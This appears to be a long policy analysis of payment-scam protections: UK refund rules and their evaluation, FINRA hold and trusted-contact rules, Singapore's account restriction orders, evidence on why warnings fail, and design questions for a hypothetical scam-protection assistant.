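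Frontier, a consultancy working for the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), asked firms what they did in response. Many improved the software that monitors payments, set up specialist fraud teams or wrote warnings for particular kinds of scam. Some stopped relying on simple limits on payment size. Staff phoned customers in the riskiest cases to "break the spell". One firm outside the old code said its new liability led the chief executive to review its fraud controls, and that its losses were then about 50% below forecast. Firms inside the code more often said that the rules had sped up work they had already planned.

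A bank stands to owe far more for letting a scam through than for delaying an honest payment. If it lets a £10,000 scam through, it may owe £5,000. If it holds an honest £10,000 payment for three days, it owes the customer perhaps a few pounds of interest, plus any late fee. Staff time and the risk of losing annoyed customers still limit how many payments it will hold. Technology companies have less incentive to stop scams, because they owe nothing under the refund rules when one succeeds. UK Finance reports that 66% of APP fraud cases begin online and another 17% through telecoms, and it wants firms in those industries to contribute.

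### Whether the refunds reduced fraud

The refund rules applied to every bank at once, so Frontier could not compare affected banks with unaffected ones. Instead, it compared April to December 2023, before the PSR published its final rules, with the year from October 2024, adjusting for the summer peak in fraud. It used data from 23 firms that handle 95% of payments over Faster Payments, the system behind most British bank transfers, along with 15 survey responses and 25 interviews. It assigned each scam to the month of the payment and, to keep the comparison fair, counted only scams that victims reported within six months.

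On this measure, the value of APP fraud was 21% lower after the refunds began, a fall of £73 million a year. Losses fell from £181 to £116 per £1 million sent. The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700, but rose again in spring and summer 2025, mostly in small purchase scams.

Frontier estimates that firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on preventing fraud, handling claims and reporting. Subtracting that from the £73 million leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. The industry's total spending on refunds hardly changed, because banks refunded a larger share of a smaller amount.

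It is harder to say how much of the fall is due to the refunds. Frontier's best evidence is that the firms with the worst records improved most. The five that had received the most fraud for their size cut their rates by 52% to 94%, while none of the five that had received the least cut its rate by more than 23%. This is consistent with liability having made a difference, but firms with unusually bad figures in one period tend to have better ones in the next anyway, and some of these firms were only catching up with controls that other banks already had. Frontier concludes that the refunds were "at least partially" responsible. When the PSR announced the results of an evaluation of its own policy, it attributed the whole fall to that policy.

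The policy's effect may also have been larger than 21%, because Frontier assumes that fraud would otherwise have stayed at its 2023 level, even though online payments were growing and scammers were getting better tools.

Some of the fraud may have moved to payments abroad, which the refunds don't cover. Consumers' losses on those payments rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier can't tell how much of the rise the policy caused. If the policy caused all of it, and if scams that victims are slow to report fell as much as the others (worth another £18 million a year), the net result would be close to zero, between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. That range excludes any inconvenience to honest customers and any distress that victims avoided.

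### Why reported losses rose 19%

UK Finance's figures seem to contradict all this. They show APP losses rising 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million, which is 25% more than in 2023, Frontier's base year.

Much of the difference comes from timing. UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, and Frontier counts it when the victim pays. Victims of fake investments may believe in them for a year or more. Refundee, a firm that represents victims, found an average delay of up to 18 months in 594 investment cases. Many of the claims that banks closed in 2025 were therefore for payments made before the refund rules existed. UK Finance also includes business accounts and payments abroad. When Frontier counted its data by claim date and left out investment scams, its trend broadly matched UK Finance's.

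But late reporting doesn't fully account for the rapid rise in investment, romance, purchase and advance-fee scams, according to UK Finance. Losses from all four reached record levels in 2025. Losses rose again to £316 million in the first half of 2026, 22% more than a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). The share of claims that date from before October 2024 must be shrinking, so late reporting probably explains less of this rise than of the last one.

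The two sets of figures can both be right if banks have got better at stopping some scams but not others. Losses to scammers posing as the police or a bank, as in the safe-account call, fell to £55.5 million in 2025, the lowest since 2020. Losses to investment scams were £221.5 million. UK Finance says victims of investment scams are likely to pay regardless of warnings because they trust the payee, and that the first payments are often too small to look odd. Frontier can't yet judge investment scams because too few of the victims since October 2024 have come forward.

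### What honest customers put up with

Frontier found that fraud controls had made paying harder for some people, but it couldn't measure how much harder. Firms gave it no comparable data on how long payments took, how many payments were held, what share of alerts were false positives or how many legitimate payments were delayed. In November 2024 the FCA had told firms to record the length and outcome of every delay under the new rule. Even those records would leave some doubt about which delays were false alarms, because a payment that goes through after a hold may be legitimate or may come from a victim who insisted on making it.

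The remaining evidence is mostly interviews and survey answers. Firms reported using more warnings, questions, delays and freezes. One told Frontier Economics that it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before" and admitted that customers found this a nuisance. Another said it held more payments after the rules came in, but had since become faster at clearing them and now stopped fewer genuine ones. Several expected fewer false alarms as their software improved.

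The extra checks apply mainly to cryptocurrency, international payments, accounts that might be collecting stolen money, and customers who seem vulnerable. One firm said it concentrated on people who weren't "tech savvy" and on older customers with large balances, to avoid inconveniencing everyone else. That may catch more fraud per check, but a sharp 80-year-old with savings then waits for her money more often than a careless 30-year-old. Another firm introduced blanket limits on cryptocurrency and international payments after long resisting them.

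Delays can hurt businesses more than individuals, because their payments are usually larger. A hold can disrupt wages, supplies or a property purchase. Frozen accounts can be worse than delayed payments. A consumer organisation described a victim who could hardly move and relied on online banking, so losing access harmed her further. Some people also feared that banks would close accounts when they couldn't tell honest customers from criminals. Frontier judged this risk limited, because several large banks said they hadn't needed to change how they screened customers.

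The clearest number concerns open banking, which lets a customer pay from a bank account through another company's app or website. One open banking company said the share of payments that customers completed fell by about 10 percentage points when a bank began asking them to use a card reader the first time they paid a merchant this way. Few of the lost payments can have been scams. Some customers presumably paid by card instead, so merchants may have lost fewer sales than the fall suggests. The company also showed Frontier payments that took between six and 16 screens, and reported that a bank had locked one customer out of online banking over a £13 payment. The company has an interest in fewer checks, and the £13 case may be a one-off. Its overall completion rates had been fairly stable since June 2025.

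Another firm told Frontier that it struggled to protect open banking payments as well as other payments, because it couldn't see some of the warning signs. An assistant that pays through a bank's connection to outside apps could cause the same problem. The bank would no longer see signs such as how the customer moves through its app, and the assistant would have taken over the decision to pay.

Frontier found no sign that people were abandoning bank transfers. In the first year of the refunds, the number of Faster Payments grew by 12% and their value by 8%. Frontier concluded that evidence of serious wider harm to consumers or businesses was limited. That is a fair description of the evidence, but the totals could grow even if the small share of people whose payments banks stop were having a good deal of trouble.

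Frontier couldn't put a figure on the inconvenience to customers, which could change the result. If each wrongly delayed payment cost the payer £20 in time and worry, 850,000 of them a year would cancel the lower estimate of the net benefit, and 1.45 million would cancel the higher one. The benefit to people spared a scam could also be large. Frontier calculates that there were about 34,800 fewer scams a year, and 85% of victims in a survey described long-term effects, such as trusting people less. The figure for scams is only a rough count, but there is no count at all of wrongly delayed payments.

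Firms and consumer groups told Frontier that customers who had complained about the questions sometimes came to appreciate them when they saw that the bank was trying to protect them. One firm distinguished friction for its own sake from friction that leads to a useful next step, which is roughly the difference between another warning screen and a phone call from someone who has looked at the payment.

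### When customers complain

Customers can take a dispute with their bank to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles it without a court case. Ombudsmen decide what is fair and reasonable, taking account of the law, regulators' rules and good industry practice. So even after *Philipp*, they have upheld complaints against banks that sent plainly out-of-character payments without asking the customer about them.

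In complaints about blocked payments, ombudsmen generally accept that a bank may stop a payment to check it. They are more likely to award compensation for problems afterwards, such as needless delay or poor communication. The ombudsman service told Frontier that it received relatively few complaints about delays. This is only mildly reassuring, because someone whose money arrives two days late has little reason to start a formal dispute.

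When a customer has ignored a warning, ombudsmen consider how closely it matched the scam and whether a better one would have changed the customer's mind. They give little weight to a general message that appears on every large payment. The customer may get back only part of the money, or none of it, if bank staff described the scam accurately and the customer then lied to get the payment through.

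Under the new rules, banks have rejected only about 3% of claims by value because the customer wasn't careful enough. Some told Frontier that this exception was hard to use even when they thought a customer had been careless. But use varied widely, with one firm applying it in more than a quarter of cases and others never doing so. Firms also differed in how often they identified customers as vulnerable, from 2% to 38% of claims. A vulnerable customer can get a refund despite ignoring a warning, so whether the man with the safe-account call gets his money back could depend on his bank.

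## American brokers' holds and trusted contacts

An American broker can hold a suspicious payment for up to 55 business days, or about 11 weeks, while a British bank has at most four to decide about one. FINRA, the brokers' regulator, wants to raise their limit to 145 business days. Brokers also ask each customer to name someone they can call if something seems wrong, much as an assistant might be set up to alert a user's family.

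### How a hold works

FINRA's Rule 2165 applies only to customers who are at least 65 or too impaired to protect their own interests. FINRA counts temporary impairments too, such as those from addiction or a passing illness. If the man who got the safe-account call kept his $40,000 with a broker, his age alone would bring him under the rule.

The firm may hold a withdrawal or a trade if it reasonably believes that someone has exploited the customer, is exploiting them, or has tried or will try to. Only supervisory, compliance or legal staff can impose the hold, so an adviser worried about a call has to convince one of them. The hold applies to the suspicious transaction. The firm may restrict the whole account, but it must still let through legitimate payments, such as regular bills.

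The firm must start an internal review immediately and, within two business days, tell the trusted contact and everyone authorised to use the account about the hold and the reason for it. The hold's maximum length depends on what happens next. The table gives total lengths and ignores public holidays.

| Stage | Maximum length so far | What the firm needs |
|---|---|---|
| Initial hold | 15 business days (3 weeks) | A reasonable belief that exploitation is involved |
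| First extension | 25 business days (5 weeks) | An internal review that supports the belief |
| Second extension | 55 business days (11 weeks) | A report to a state regulator, agency or court, and a continuing belief |
| Three further extensions, proposed in 2026 | 85, 115 and 145 business days (17, 23 and 29 weeks) | Efforts to follow up with the authority, no reply from it, and a continuing belief |

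An authority can also ask for a longer hold, and a phone call is enough if the firm keeps a record of it.

Rule 2165 permits holds but doesn't require them. It is a safe harbour that protects a firm which follows its steps from certain other FINRA rules that a hold might otherwise break, including those on fair dealing and the handling of customers' money. A firm convinced that a son is robbing his mother could therefore still send him the money without breaking Rule 2165. PIABA (2026), a group of lawyers who represent investors, calls this its main concern about the rules. FINRA answers that the safe harbour balances protection for investors against the liability of firms that act in good faith, and that firms which let a suspicious payment through may face complaints and lawsuits anyway. That risk is a weaker incentive than the British refund rules, because the customer has to bring a claim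 and win it.

### A shorter delay for customers of any age

A recently widowed man of 50 probably falls outside Rule 2165, though some brokers' account agreements would still let them delay his payment. FINRA's proposed Rule 2166 would give every broker a safe harbour for a short delay when it reasonably believes that someone is trying to defraud a customer, whatever the customer's age or health.

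FINRA calls this delay a "speed bump". The firm would use it to try to reach the customer away from the scammer's influence, explain the kind of scam it suspects and persuade the customer to stop. If the customer still wanted to pay when the delay ended, the firm could no longer rely on the new rule to hold the money.

In January 2026 FINRA proposed a hold of up to five business days. It had considered ten but worried about missed investments and the customer's right to decide. Brokers and advocacy groups asked for longer, and the version that FINRA (2026) filed on 13 August allows ten. According to InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (2026), FINRA argues in the filing that ten days give firms more time to investigate, reach the customer and perhaps arrange a meeting, but acknowledges that customers would wait longer for their money.

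The proposal in the January notice defines fraud as a deceptive scheme by a third party that leads to a request based on false or misleading information. FINRA wants this read broadly, to include identity theft and account takeovers. But the definition doesn't seem to cover a carer who wears a customer down without lying, so Rule 2165 would remain the main protection for many victims of relatives and carers.

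None of these changes is in force yet. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that approves FINRA's rules, had published no decision on them by 20 November 2026, according to its *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* page. Congress has moved faster on a similar power for mutual funds. The House passed the Financial Exploitation Prevention Act by 414 votes to 2 in June (InvestmentNews, 2026, *House passes bipartisan bill to shield seniors from investment fraud*). The Senate approved it unanimously on 18 November, and advisers' groups are pressing the White House to sign it (Almazora, 2026, *Senate passes elder fraud bill letting mutual funds pause redemptions*).

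### The evidence for longer holds

FINRA's figures come from a survey of its member firms in 2020, when holds could last only 25 business days. About 53% of the firms that responded had been unable to resolve a matter within that time. When asked how long these slower matters took on average, 35% of respondents chose 26 to 50 business days and 59% chose 51 to 100. From this, FINRA estimates that about 28% of firms have cases that last more than 50 days.

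The survey is good evidence that some cases last longer than the present limit, but it counts firms rather than cases. A broker with one slow case in 500 counts the same as a broker whose cases are all slow. FINRA also says the data suggest that most matters are resolved within 55 days. That may be true, but the published percentages can't establish it.

The other support comes from the National Adult Protective Services Association, which represents the agencies that investigate abuse of older and vulnerable adults. It told FINRA that investigations average about 55 business days across all kinds of abuse, and that financial cases can stay open for more than a year. Even 145 business days would be too short for those longer cases.

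Brokers also told FINRA that some agencies never answer their requests for updates. The proposed extensions are meant for such cases, since a firm can use them only if the authority hasn't replied, not counting automatic acknowledgements. A customer could therefore wait 29 weeks for their money because an overworked agency never looked at the case, and nobody outside the firm would have judged whether the suspicion was right.

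To support the short delay, FINRA cites research about how scams work. An experiment by Katharina Kircanski and colleagues (2018) tried to make people excited or angry, and those who became so were more willing to buy falsely advertised items. FINRA also cites a survey by Marguerite DeLiema, Yiting Li and Gary Mottola (2023) of 1,375 people who had reported scams, in which those who already knew about a scam were less likely to lose money to it. These findings make it plausible that a few days and a good explanation would help, but neither study tested a delay.

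FINRA doesn't estimate how many holds protected a real victim or how many stopped a legitimate transaction, such as a house purchase. The same figures are missing in Britain. FINRA lists likely costs to investors, including missed opportunities, disrupted payments and the trouble of moving to another broker, but says it is "unable to gauge their magnitude".

Some of these costs could be large. Because Rule 2165 covers trades as well as withdrawals, a broker could hold a 70-year-old woman's sale of $40,000 of shares for three weeks. If the price fell by 10% in that time and the broker's suspicion was unfounded, the hold would have cost her $4,000.

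### Objections, and how FINRA responded

SIFMA, the brokers' main trade group, broadly supports the plans (SIFMA, *FINRA Regulatory Notice 26-02*, 2026). The American Securities Association, another industry group, supports short delays but warns that long holds could lock older people out of their accounts (InvestmentNews, *American Securities Association urges tweaks to FINRA elder‑fraud proposal*, 2026). Its president, Chris Iacovella, objected to "months-long freezes" for customers who have done nothing wrong. The association also opposes broad collection of customers' data.

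A long hold can harm the person it is supposed to protect. In its letter to FINRA, the state securities regulators' association, NASAA (2026), recalled comments it had received in 2015 on its own model law. Commenters described unpaid bills, bounced cheques and disrupted medical care, and said some older adults had split or stopped their prescribed medicines while they waited for money. These reports don't show how often such harm occurs. NASAA asked FINRA to publish data supporting the longer limit or explain what else it was relying on.

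FINRA responds mainly by pointing to its safeguards. The firm must follow up with the authority, keep records, renew the hold in steps of 30 business days and keep paying legitimate bills. Paying those bills would prevent much of the harm that NASAA describes, provided the firm can tell which payments are legitimate. A monthly electricity bill is easy to recognize, but a first payment to a private nurse may look just like the payments that worry the firm. FINRA kept the 145-day limit in its August filing.

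NASAA also wants examples of what counts as a "reasonable belief". It expects that without them, some firms will act on a payment's size and others on its frequency or on behaviour that merely seems odd. But British firms worried that their regulator's draft list would cause needless delays. A company designing an assistant could address both concerns by using such a list only to decide when to ask a question.

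FINRA wants to let specialist fraud staff impose holds as well. NASAA would rather have them investigate and leave the decision to a smaller group who know the customer's history. A device agent has no such group, so unless its maker provides for a second opinion, the software that detects a problem also decides the response.

### Trusted contacts

A hold gives the firm time, which it can use to talk to the customer's trusted contact. FINRA's Rule 4512 requires brokers to make reasonable efforts to get the name of a trusted contact when anyone other than an institution opens an account. The firm may call the contact if it can't reach the customer, is concerned about the customer's health, or suspects exploitation. The role gives the contact no power over the account.

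About 42% of investors say they have named a trusted contact, up from 38% in 2021, and 53% say they haven't, according to a 2024 survey by FINRA's foundation. Of those without a contact, 81% don't recall a firm ever asking them to name one, and 49% say they would be willing to. If all the willing investors did so, the share with a contact would rise to about 68%. Many people may just need someone to ask them, which an assistant could easily do.

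FINRA thinks the words "trusted contact" also put people off, so it wants to let firms say "emergency contact" instead. NASAA fears that customers will then think of a call from a hospital. A neighbour with a spare key is a sensible person to call after a fall, but the customer may not want her to know about a $60,000 withdrawal. An assistant that used the emergency contact stored in a user's phone would make the same mistake of treating someone chosen for medical emergencies as a contact for financial ones.

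These surveys measure how many people name a trusted contact, but not how often calling one prevents a loss. The case for calling is still strong when the exploiter is a stranger. For example, a daughter can quickly tell a broker that nobody in the family is buying property, and her father may believe her even if he doesn't believe the firm.

Calling the trusted contact can harm the customer if he is the one exploiting her. The call would give him time to coach her, prepare documents or try another account, and he might punish her for talking. Rule 2165 therefore doesn't require the firm to notify anyone it reasonably believes is involved in the exploitation, and proposed Rule 2166 has the same exception. If it doesn't call him, the firm still has the customer and the authorities to contact. NASAA suggests inviting customers to name a second contact, in case the first is unreachable or compromised.

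### How often the exploiter is a relative

Relatives were responsible for 70% of the cases that staff stopped in the BankSafe trial, while strangers accounted for 80% of the activity in FinCEN's reports. Neither source is a representative sample of victims.

The difference matters to an assistant that alerts someone whenever it suspects exploitation. Suppose it catches 100 real cases, and that when the victim knows the exploiter, the exploiter is also the alert contact half the time. If the victim knows the exploiter in 20 of the cases, 10 alerts go to the exploiter, compared with 35 if the victim knows the exploiter in 70. The half is a guess, and it could easily be too low on phones, because the relative who offers to set up an older person's phone is often the one who helps with her money.

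Most relatives who help in this way are honest, and by either figure most alerts would reach someone other than the exploiter. So dropping alerts altogether would be a mistake.

### When a relative controls the phone

A son might buy his 82-year-old mother a phone, choose the passcode, add his own fingerprint and enter himself as the person the assistant should alert. This gives her useful protection against strangers if he is honest, but if he is stealing from her, he can give the assistant instructions in her name, read its warnings and receive its alerts.

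The brokers' rules would at least have required her to choose the contact. NASAA wants firms to confirm that the contact is the person the customer named and to ask again at least once a year. An assistant could treat a contact entered during set-up as provisional until the user confirms the choice later. This safeguard is modest because the son can tap "yes" himself. It would help more if she could name a second person from another household, and if both people heard about any attempt to remove one of them.

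The contact should also have no more power than a broker's trusted contact. Some families will want the son to approve large payments or decide which ones trigger a warning. If he can do that from his own phone, he has a good deal of control over her money without a power of attorney or any check on his authority. A relative who has legal authority can show the bank the document that grants it.

The passcode is a harder problem because it shows only that someone who knows the code has unlocked the phone, and the son knows it. For a large payment to a new account, the assistant could ask for the mother's face or for a bank PIN that only she should have. He might still hold the phone up to her or stand beside her while she types, but the check stops him from emptying the account while she is asleep, and she learns that a payment is happening.

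FINRA counts an email or a voicemail as notice of a hold, so a brokerage firm can meet its duty to inform the mother by sending a message that only her son will read. If the firm suspects him, it has to reach her some other way, perhaps on a landline or at a meeting in its office. An assistant can reach her only through the phone, and it may not be able to tell who is using it.

For that reason, the assistant shouldn't display an accusation. A message saying that her son may be exploiting her could be false, and if it is true, he may see it. The assistant could say that it can't make this payment and that she can arrange it with her bank. It shouldn't claim a technical fault, because she may be reading the message and is entitled to an honest answer.

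Alerting the son and making the payment are separate decisions. The assistant could skip him whenever he would receive the money, asked for the payment or has just changed the alert settings, and alert the second contact instead if there is one. It can do this without concluding that he is a thief. If she is paying him back $60 for groceries, it should just send the money.

One common scam calls for contacting the son instead. A stranger texts the mother, claims to be her son with a new number, and asks for $3,000 to cover an urgent bill. An assistant that believed the text would treat the son as the payee and leave him out, although one call to his old number would expose the scam. The assistant should therefore skip a trusted contact only when the request comes from a number or account it already knows to be that person's. If the number is new, it should suggest that she call the old one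 before she pays.

If the son is the exploiter and there is no second contact, the assistant can only decline to send the money, whereas a broker can hold it and report him to an agency with the power to investigate. Declining may be enough if he then has to take his mother to a branch, where a teller can see them together and ask to speak to her alone. If he knows the password to her banking app, he can make the transfer himself, and only the bank can stop it.

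## Singapore's account restrictions for people who reject scam warnings

In April 2024 a customer of the Singapore bank OCBC asked to transfer S$20,000 (about US$15,400) abroad, saying it was a loan to a friend. Five officers from the bank and the police suspected a scam and phoned her at least five times, for over half an hour each time, according to the legal information site SingaporeLegalAdvice. She sent the money anyway. By the time she realised it was a scam, she had lost S$130,000 and had S$600 left.

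Until the Protection from Scams Act took effect on 1 July 2025, neither banks nor the police in Singapore had the legal power to stop a customer who insisted on paying a suspected scammer. The Act lets the police restrict a person's accounts at all the main banks, against their will, for up to 180 days. By comparison, a British bank has four business days to decide on a payment, and an American broker can hold money for weeks, but only money kept with that broker.

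### When the police may restrict an account

Under a restriction order, banks must not let the person transfer money, withdraw it or borrow. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025), the police send the order to the seven banks that manage most consumer deposits, and to a smaller bank if they suspect the person will use that bank to pay the scammer. The orders don't cover cryptocurrency exchanges or e-wallets.

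The *Protection from Scams Act 2025*, reproduced by LawPlayer (2025), sets two conditions for an order restricting a person's accounts. An officer must have reason to believe that the person will send money to a scammer, withdraw cash for one, or borrow to benefit one. The order must also be necessary to protect the person, given how long the police, relatives or others need to reduce the risk.

Neither condition mentions age, illness or decision-making capacity. The Act depends on what the scammer is doing, so it applies equally to a confused 85-year-old and a healthy 35-year-old. In *Second Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill*, Sun Xueling (2025) gave Parliament the example of a 33-year-old man. He had put S$200,000 into a fake investment recommended by someone he met on a dating platform, and then tried to borrow more from his parents.

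Sun, the minister of state who presented the Bill, said the police would use the orders only as a last resort. For example, they might not need an order if the victim agreed to let a trusted sibling watch the account. They also consider whether the victim still believes the scammer and is still in contact with them.

The Act is poorly suited to cases of exploitation by relatives and carers. It defines a scammer as someone who has dealt with the victim remotely, such as by phone or online. A son who texts his mother could fall within that definition, but Sun said that in cases involving people the victim knows in real life, the police would act only on "clear and incontrovertible evidence" of an offence.

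An order lasts up to 30 days. The police can cancel it early or extend it five times, by up to 30 days each time. After the last extension, the order expires even if the victim is still determined to pay. Sun told Parliament that responsibility must then lie with the individual.

While an order is in force, the person has to ask the police for money to live on. The police allow a fixed sum for daily expenses and may allow more if the person proves they need it, for example with a medical bill or a rent demand. Automatic bill payments also stop, because the banks said they couldn't exempt them without major changes to their systems. For the same reason, an order freezes every joint account, so a husband can lose access to his own money because a scammer has deceived his wife, though he can also apply for access.

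The director of the police's Commercial Affairs Department, or a deputy, approves each order. The victim or a joint account holder can appeal to the Commissioner of Police, but the order stays in force during the appeal. The Commissioner may decide from the documents without a hearing, and the decision is final.

Hazel Poa, a member of Parliament, suggested letting people opt out of the scheme. Sun replied that the time limit and the last-resort policy already balanced protection against autonomy. An opt-out signed during a scam would be useless, since the scammer would tell the victim to sign it. Someone who opted out years earlier, with no scammer involved, would be much more likely to have chosen freely.

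### The first 12 orders

The police had issued 12 restriction orders by 15 February 2026, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). They had lifted one early because the person was no longer at risk. Two had lasted the maximum time the law allows, and nine were still in force. Ten recipients had asked for money for daily expenses, and the police had approved their requests. The other two hadn't asked to withdraw or transfer anything.

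Before the Act passed, the ministry expected five to ten orders a month, which would have meant roughly 40 to 75 by that date. The police may be keeping strictly to the last-resort policy, or persuading more people than they expected. Sun said in 2025 that the police didn't track how often they succeeded in persuading victims, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

The approvals are reassuring, but they don't show how long anyone waited for money for groceries. He Ting Ru asked for the average time in *Speech by He Ting Ru On Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (2026). Goh Pei Ming, a senior minister of state, replied in *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (2026) that the police handle such requests "quickly". Goh also said that looser restrictions, which might have let bills through automatically, weren't necessary for now.

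The first order went to a 75-year-old woman who believed she was helping Elon Musk save his business. Scammers had used AI to impersonate him on video calls, and over about three years she sent them S$600,000 from the savings she shared with her husband. In April 2025 her bank, Standard Chartered, noticed an attempt to send S$67,000, and the police contacted her family. She still wouldn't believe them, according to Mothership's *S'pore woman, 75, thought she was speaking to Elon Musk, transferred S$600,000* (2026). The police issued the order on 10 July.

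She then tried to sell the family home, and when her husband refused, she told him she wanted a divorce after 50 years of marriage. Doctors diagnosed her with psychosis in late 2025. The police extended the order five times, until January 2026. Her daughters have since taken over her finances under a lasting power of attorney, a document in which a person chooses someone to act for them if they lose mental capacity. They told the Straits Times that their mother still talks to "Musk", in an interview The Star republished as *Elon Musk ‘needed’ her to save his business* (2026).

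The same article describes a man in his seventies, "Charlie", who put S$8,000, most of his savings, into a fake trading app. An officer spent more than two weeks trying to convince him by phone and in person that it was a scam before the police restricted his accounts in November 2025. The app showed S$80,000 in profits, so he couldn't see how he was losing money. He changed his mind in January, when he tried to withdraw the profits and couldn't.

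In both cases the order provided time but didn't persuade anyone. Charlie's scam eventually became obvious, and the woman's family found another legal way to protect her money. The police probably helped choose these stories, since the daughters gave their interview at a police complex. No similar account has been published about the other person whose order had reached the maximum length by February, so that person may have resumed paying as soon as it ended.

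### Why 12 orders didn't cause the fall in national losses

Singapore's scam losses have fallen since the Act began, from S$500.2 million in the first half of 2025 to S$410.6 million in the first half of 2026, a drop of 17.9%, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). The opposition politician Fadli Fawzi put losses for the whole of 2025 at S$913.1 million in *Speech by Fadli Fawzi On Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (2026). That leaves about S$413 million for the second half of 2025, so nearly all of the drop came in the Act's first six months.

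The drop in losses came at the right time for the police orders to have caused it, but it was too large. Even if the police had issued all 12 orders by December, each would have had to prevent more than S$7 million in losses in those months to explain the drop. By comparison, the woman who believed in Musk lost S$600,000 in three years, and Charlie lost S$8,000. Scam cases had also begun to fall before the Act came into force. In the first half of 2025, there were 26% fewer cases than a year earlier, and losses were 4% lower.

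Sun had warned Parliament that the Act alone might not significantly reduce the number of scams. Other measures affected far more people. In the first half of 2026, the police disrupted 47,500 mobile lines and 52,200 malicious websites. They also ordered Apple, Google and Meta to act against impersonation. Since October 2025, banks and phone companies have restricted services to people caught lending their accounts to scammers.

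A fairer test would follow the recipients, to see how much they tried to send during the order and whether they resumed paying afterwards.

### Why warnings fail

The OCBC customer heard more than two and a half hours of warnings. Families of scam victims describe similar failures of warnings in the forum posts that Wang and colleagues studied, 13,082 from Reddit and 3,933 from Baidu Tieba, a Chinese forum site.

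In 68.0% of the 3,979 Reddit posts that recorded how the older person reacted to the suspected scam, the person resisted or stayed involved, most often by denying the fraud or defending the scammer. Others kept in touch with the scammer, got angry with relatives or played down the risk. In 41.9% of the 1,057 Tieba posts that described relatives confronting the older person, the person still believed the scam.

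The Reddit figure includes people who merely stayed in contact or got angry, whereas the Tieba figure counts only continued belief, so the two figures don't show that older people in China are easier to convince. A closer comparison for the Tieba figure is the 45.1% of Reddit reactions in which the person denied the fraud or defended the scammer.

The type of scam makes a much bigger difference. The first column of figures below covers posts that recorded a reaction, and the second covers posts the researchers could code for losses and recovery.

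| Type of scam on Reddit | Resisted or stayed involved | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | 90.7% | 14.4% |
| Investment | 86.3% | 13.8% |
| Posing as an official or company | 31.5% | 57.7% |
| Phishing or account takeover | 28.2% | 46.9% |

A frightened person who is fooled by a fake bank officer has known the scammer for an hour, and will be relieved to learn that the threat isn't real. The victim of a romance scam has to accept that someone she has talked to every day for a year doesn't exist, and that her savings are gone. One woman on Reddit told her child that even if the man wasn't genuine, he was "someone that talks kindly to her".

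Victims also have seemingly good evidence. Charlie could see his profits, and one Tieba poster's mother-in-law said she had already withdrawn her whole investment from a scheme the poster distrusted. Someone who was right about one scam may still not be believed about the next. A Tieba poster who had recovered more than 100,000 yuan from several sellers of health products said the grandfather now agreed that those sellers were scammers, but was sure the latest one wasn't.

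Scammers also prepare victims for warnings. Stomp's *'You feel like you will lose everything'* describes a Singapore woman who lost S$250,000 to fake government officials. She said her banks had done their best to stop her, but the scammers had convinced her that the police couldn't be trusted. An assistant's warning could also fail if the scammer has told the user to expect it.

Relatives have trouble acting without the victim's agreement. On Reddit, families had locked accounts or changed passwords in 33.3% of the posts where the older person accepted the warning, but in only 8.9% of those where the person resisted. Victims also rarely recover their money. Among posts that stated an outcome after a loss, 5.5% on Reddit and 9.4% on Tieba reported recovering any of it.

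### Who writes the posts

The 68.0% doesn't measure how often warnings fail in general, because people usually go to a forum for help when they have a problem. A daughter whose father hangs up on the scammer when she tells him to has little reason to post.

This selection bias could be large. Suppose 1,000 families each warn an older relative, and 200 of the relatives resist the warning. If 10% of the families whose relative resisted write a post, but only 1% of the other 800 do, the forum gets 20 posts about resistance and eight about acceptance. About 71% of the posts describe resistance, although only 20% of the relatives resisted.

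The posts could also make warnings seem more effective than they are, because they leave out victims whose families never found out. Nearly all the posts give only one side of the story. A son who dislikes his father's new girlfriend may call her a scammer, and the father's disagreement then counts as resistance to a warning.

The differences between scam types are more trustworthy than the overall percentage, because selection would have to differ greatly between romance and impersonation scams to produce a 59-point gap. The posts also show that some people keep paying after repeated, accurate warnings, as Singapore's police had already found. An assistant therefore needs a policy for a user who has heard the warning, understood what it says and still wants to send the money.

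### The case for overriding a deceived person

The main argument for stopping the payment is that a deceived person isn't choosing what they think they are choosing. The woman in Singapore thought she was rescuing Musk's company, and would presumably have refused if she had known the S$67,000 would go to criminals.

John Stuart Mill made a similar point in *On Liberty* (1859). If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, someone may pull him back without really infringing his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. Mill added that if the danger is uncertain, others should only warn him and let him decide. His example clearly supports interrupting a victim who hasn't heard the truth, but it is less helpful when the victim has heard it for two weeks and rejects it.

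Defenders of the Act need a reason beyond the victim's mistaken belief. People are often mistaken about what they buy, and the police don't freeze a man's account because he trusts a system for winning the lottery. In a scam, someone deliberately maintains the false belief in order to take the money, so stopping the payment frustrates the scammer's plan as much as the victim's.

Payments to scammers are also hard to reverse, while the police can lift a restriction the next day. Other people may depend on the money. The couple's savings were meant to pay for the husband's heart surgery, and Sun argued that families and the government often have to support victims afterwards. The argument about harm to others needs limits, because a gambler or a very generous donor can also leave a spouse short of money. It is strongest for joint savings, because the husband has his own claim to them.

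### Unwise decisions and decision-making capacity

Opponents start from an adult's right to make decisions that others think foolish. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults can make their own decisions unless someone shows that they lack capacity. An unwise decision alone does not show this, and others must take all practicable steps to help a person decide before treating them as unable to do so.

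Under the Act, a person lacks capacity for a particular decision if they can't understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a choice. The inability must result from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. Capacity can vary over time and between decisions, so someone may be able to manage a weekly budget but not judge an investment contract.

The man with the safe-account call would normally pass this test. He misunderstands the payment because a caller lied to him, not because of an impairment, so the law on capacity gives nobody authority to decide for him. Singapore's Act fills that gap for people who have capacity but are being deceived.

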